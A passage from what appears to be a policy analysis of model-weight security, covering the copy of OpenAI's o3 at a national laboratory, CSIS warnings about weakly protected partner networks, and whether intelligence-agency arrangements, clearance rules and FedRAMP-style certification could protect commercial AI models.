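The laboratory has guards, cleared staff and a network that hackers can't reach directly over the internet. These protections probably make its copy harder to steal from abroad than one on an ordinary company server, but they don't protect OpenAI's other copies. To use invented figures, suppose thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the commercial copy in a year and a 0.5% chance of stealing the laboratory's. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 10.5%, slightly higher than if the laboratory had no copy.

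The increase may well be justified by the research, and o3 was a modest test because OpenAI had already offered the model to customers, so a stolen copy would have been less valuable than a copy of an unreleased model. No theft is publicly known, but nobody has published who at the laboratories can copy the weights rather than only query the model, or any measure of how secure the copy is.

CSIS is more concerned about the less protected networks around such a machine, where companies and laboratories also share data, training systems and online tools. A planned American Science Cloud would connect more institutions. A thief could steal valuable AI research from the weakest of these partners without entering a weapons laboratory. The agency that oversees the three laboratories lost control of some unclassified SharePoint servers in July 2025, a month before it announced that o3 was running.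 That break-in shows that capable hackers target these less protected systems, though not that Venado was vulnerable.

CSIS also warns that the government might mistake an attempt to steal a model for spying on nuclear weapons, and retaliate much more strongly than it would over a commercial theft. That risk might deter some thieves, but the benefit to an AI company is mixed, because a state determined to steal the model could attack the company's own data centres instead of the laboratory.

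### Applying these arrangements to commercial models

The NSA's help for contractors is the easiest of these arrangements to extend to AI companies, because it works on networks that stay connected to the internet and doesn't require an agency to hold the weights. A company could start receiving warnings and filtering within weeks. This would probably most help young AI companies and the small suppliers that all developers use, including the contractors through whom outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos model.

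The CIA's cloud is a better guide for models that don't serve the public. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. This and the Los Alamos example show that a finished model can be useful without an internet connection, though the same isolation would not work for a commercial chatbot. Training a new model is harder to isolate because it needs far more chips, and engineers constantly change the code. Even the pilot facilities Nevo proposes would run models but not do their main training.

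The Microsoft case suggests how rules on who may access model weights could fail. If the government required clearances for this work, a developer with too few cleared engineers might hire cleared people with little technical skill to enter commands for engineers without clearances, and the weights might be no safer than before. Requiring a skilled reviewer for every command, or an automatic check like Google's Binary Authorization, would protect the weights more directly.

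A government certificate for AI companies could have the same problems as FedRAMP. In 2025 agencies could buy ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents, and ProPublica warns that cheap introductory deals can leave agencies dependent on a supplier. An office that reviewed a developer's security after half the government had adopted its model would find it very hard to refuse approval. To avoid this, the government would have to finish the review before agencies relied on the model, and pay for enough skilled reviewers to do it quickly.
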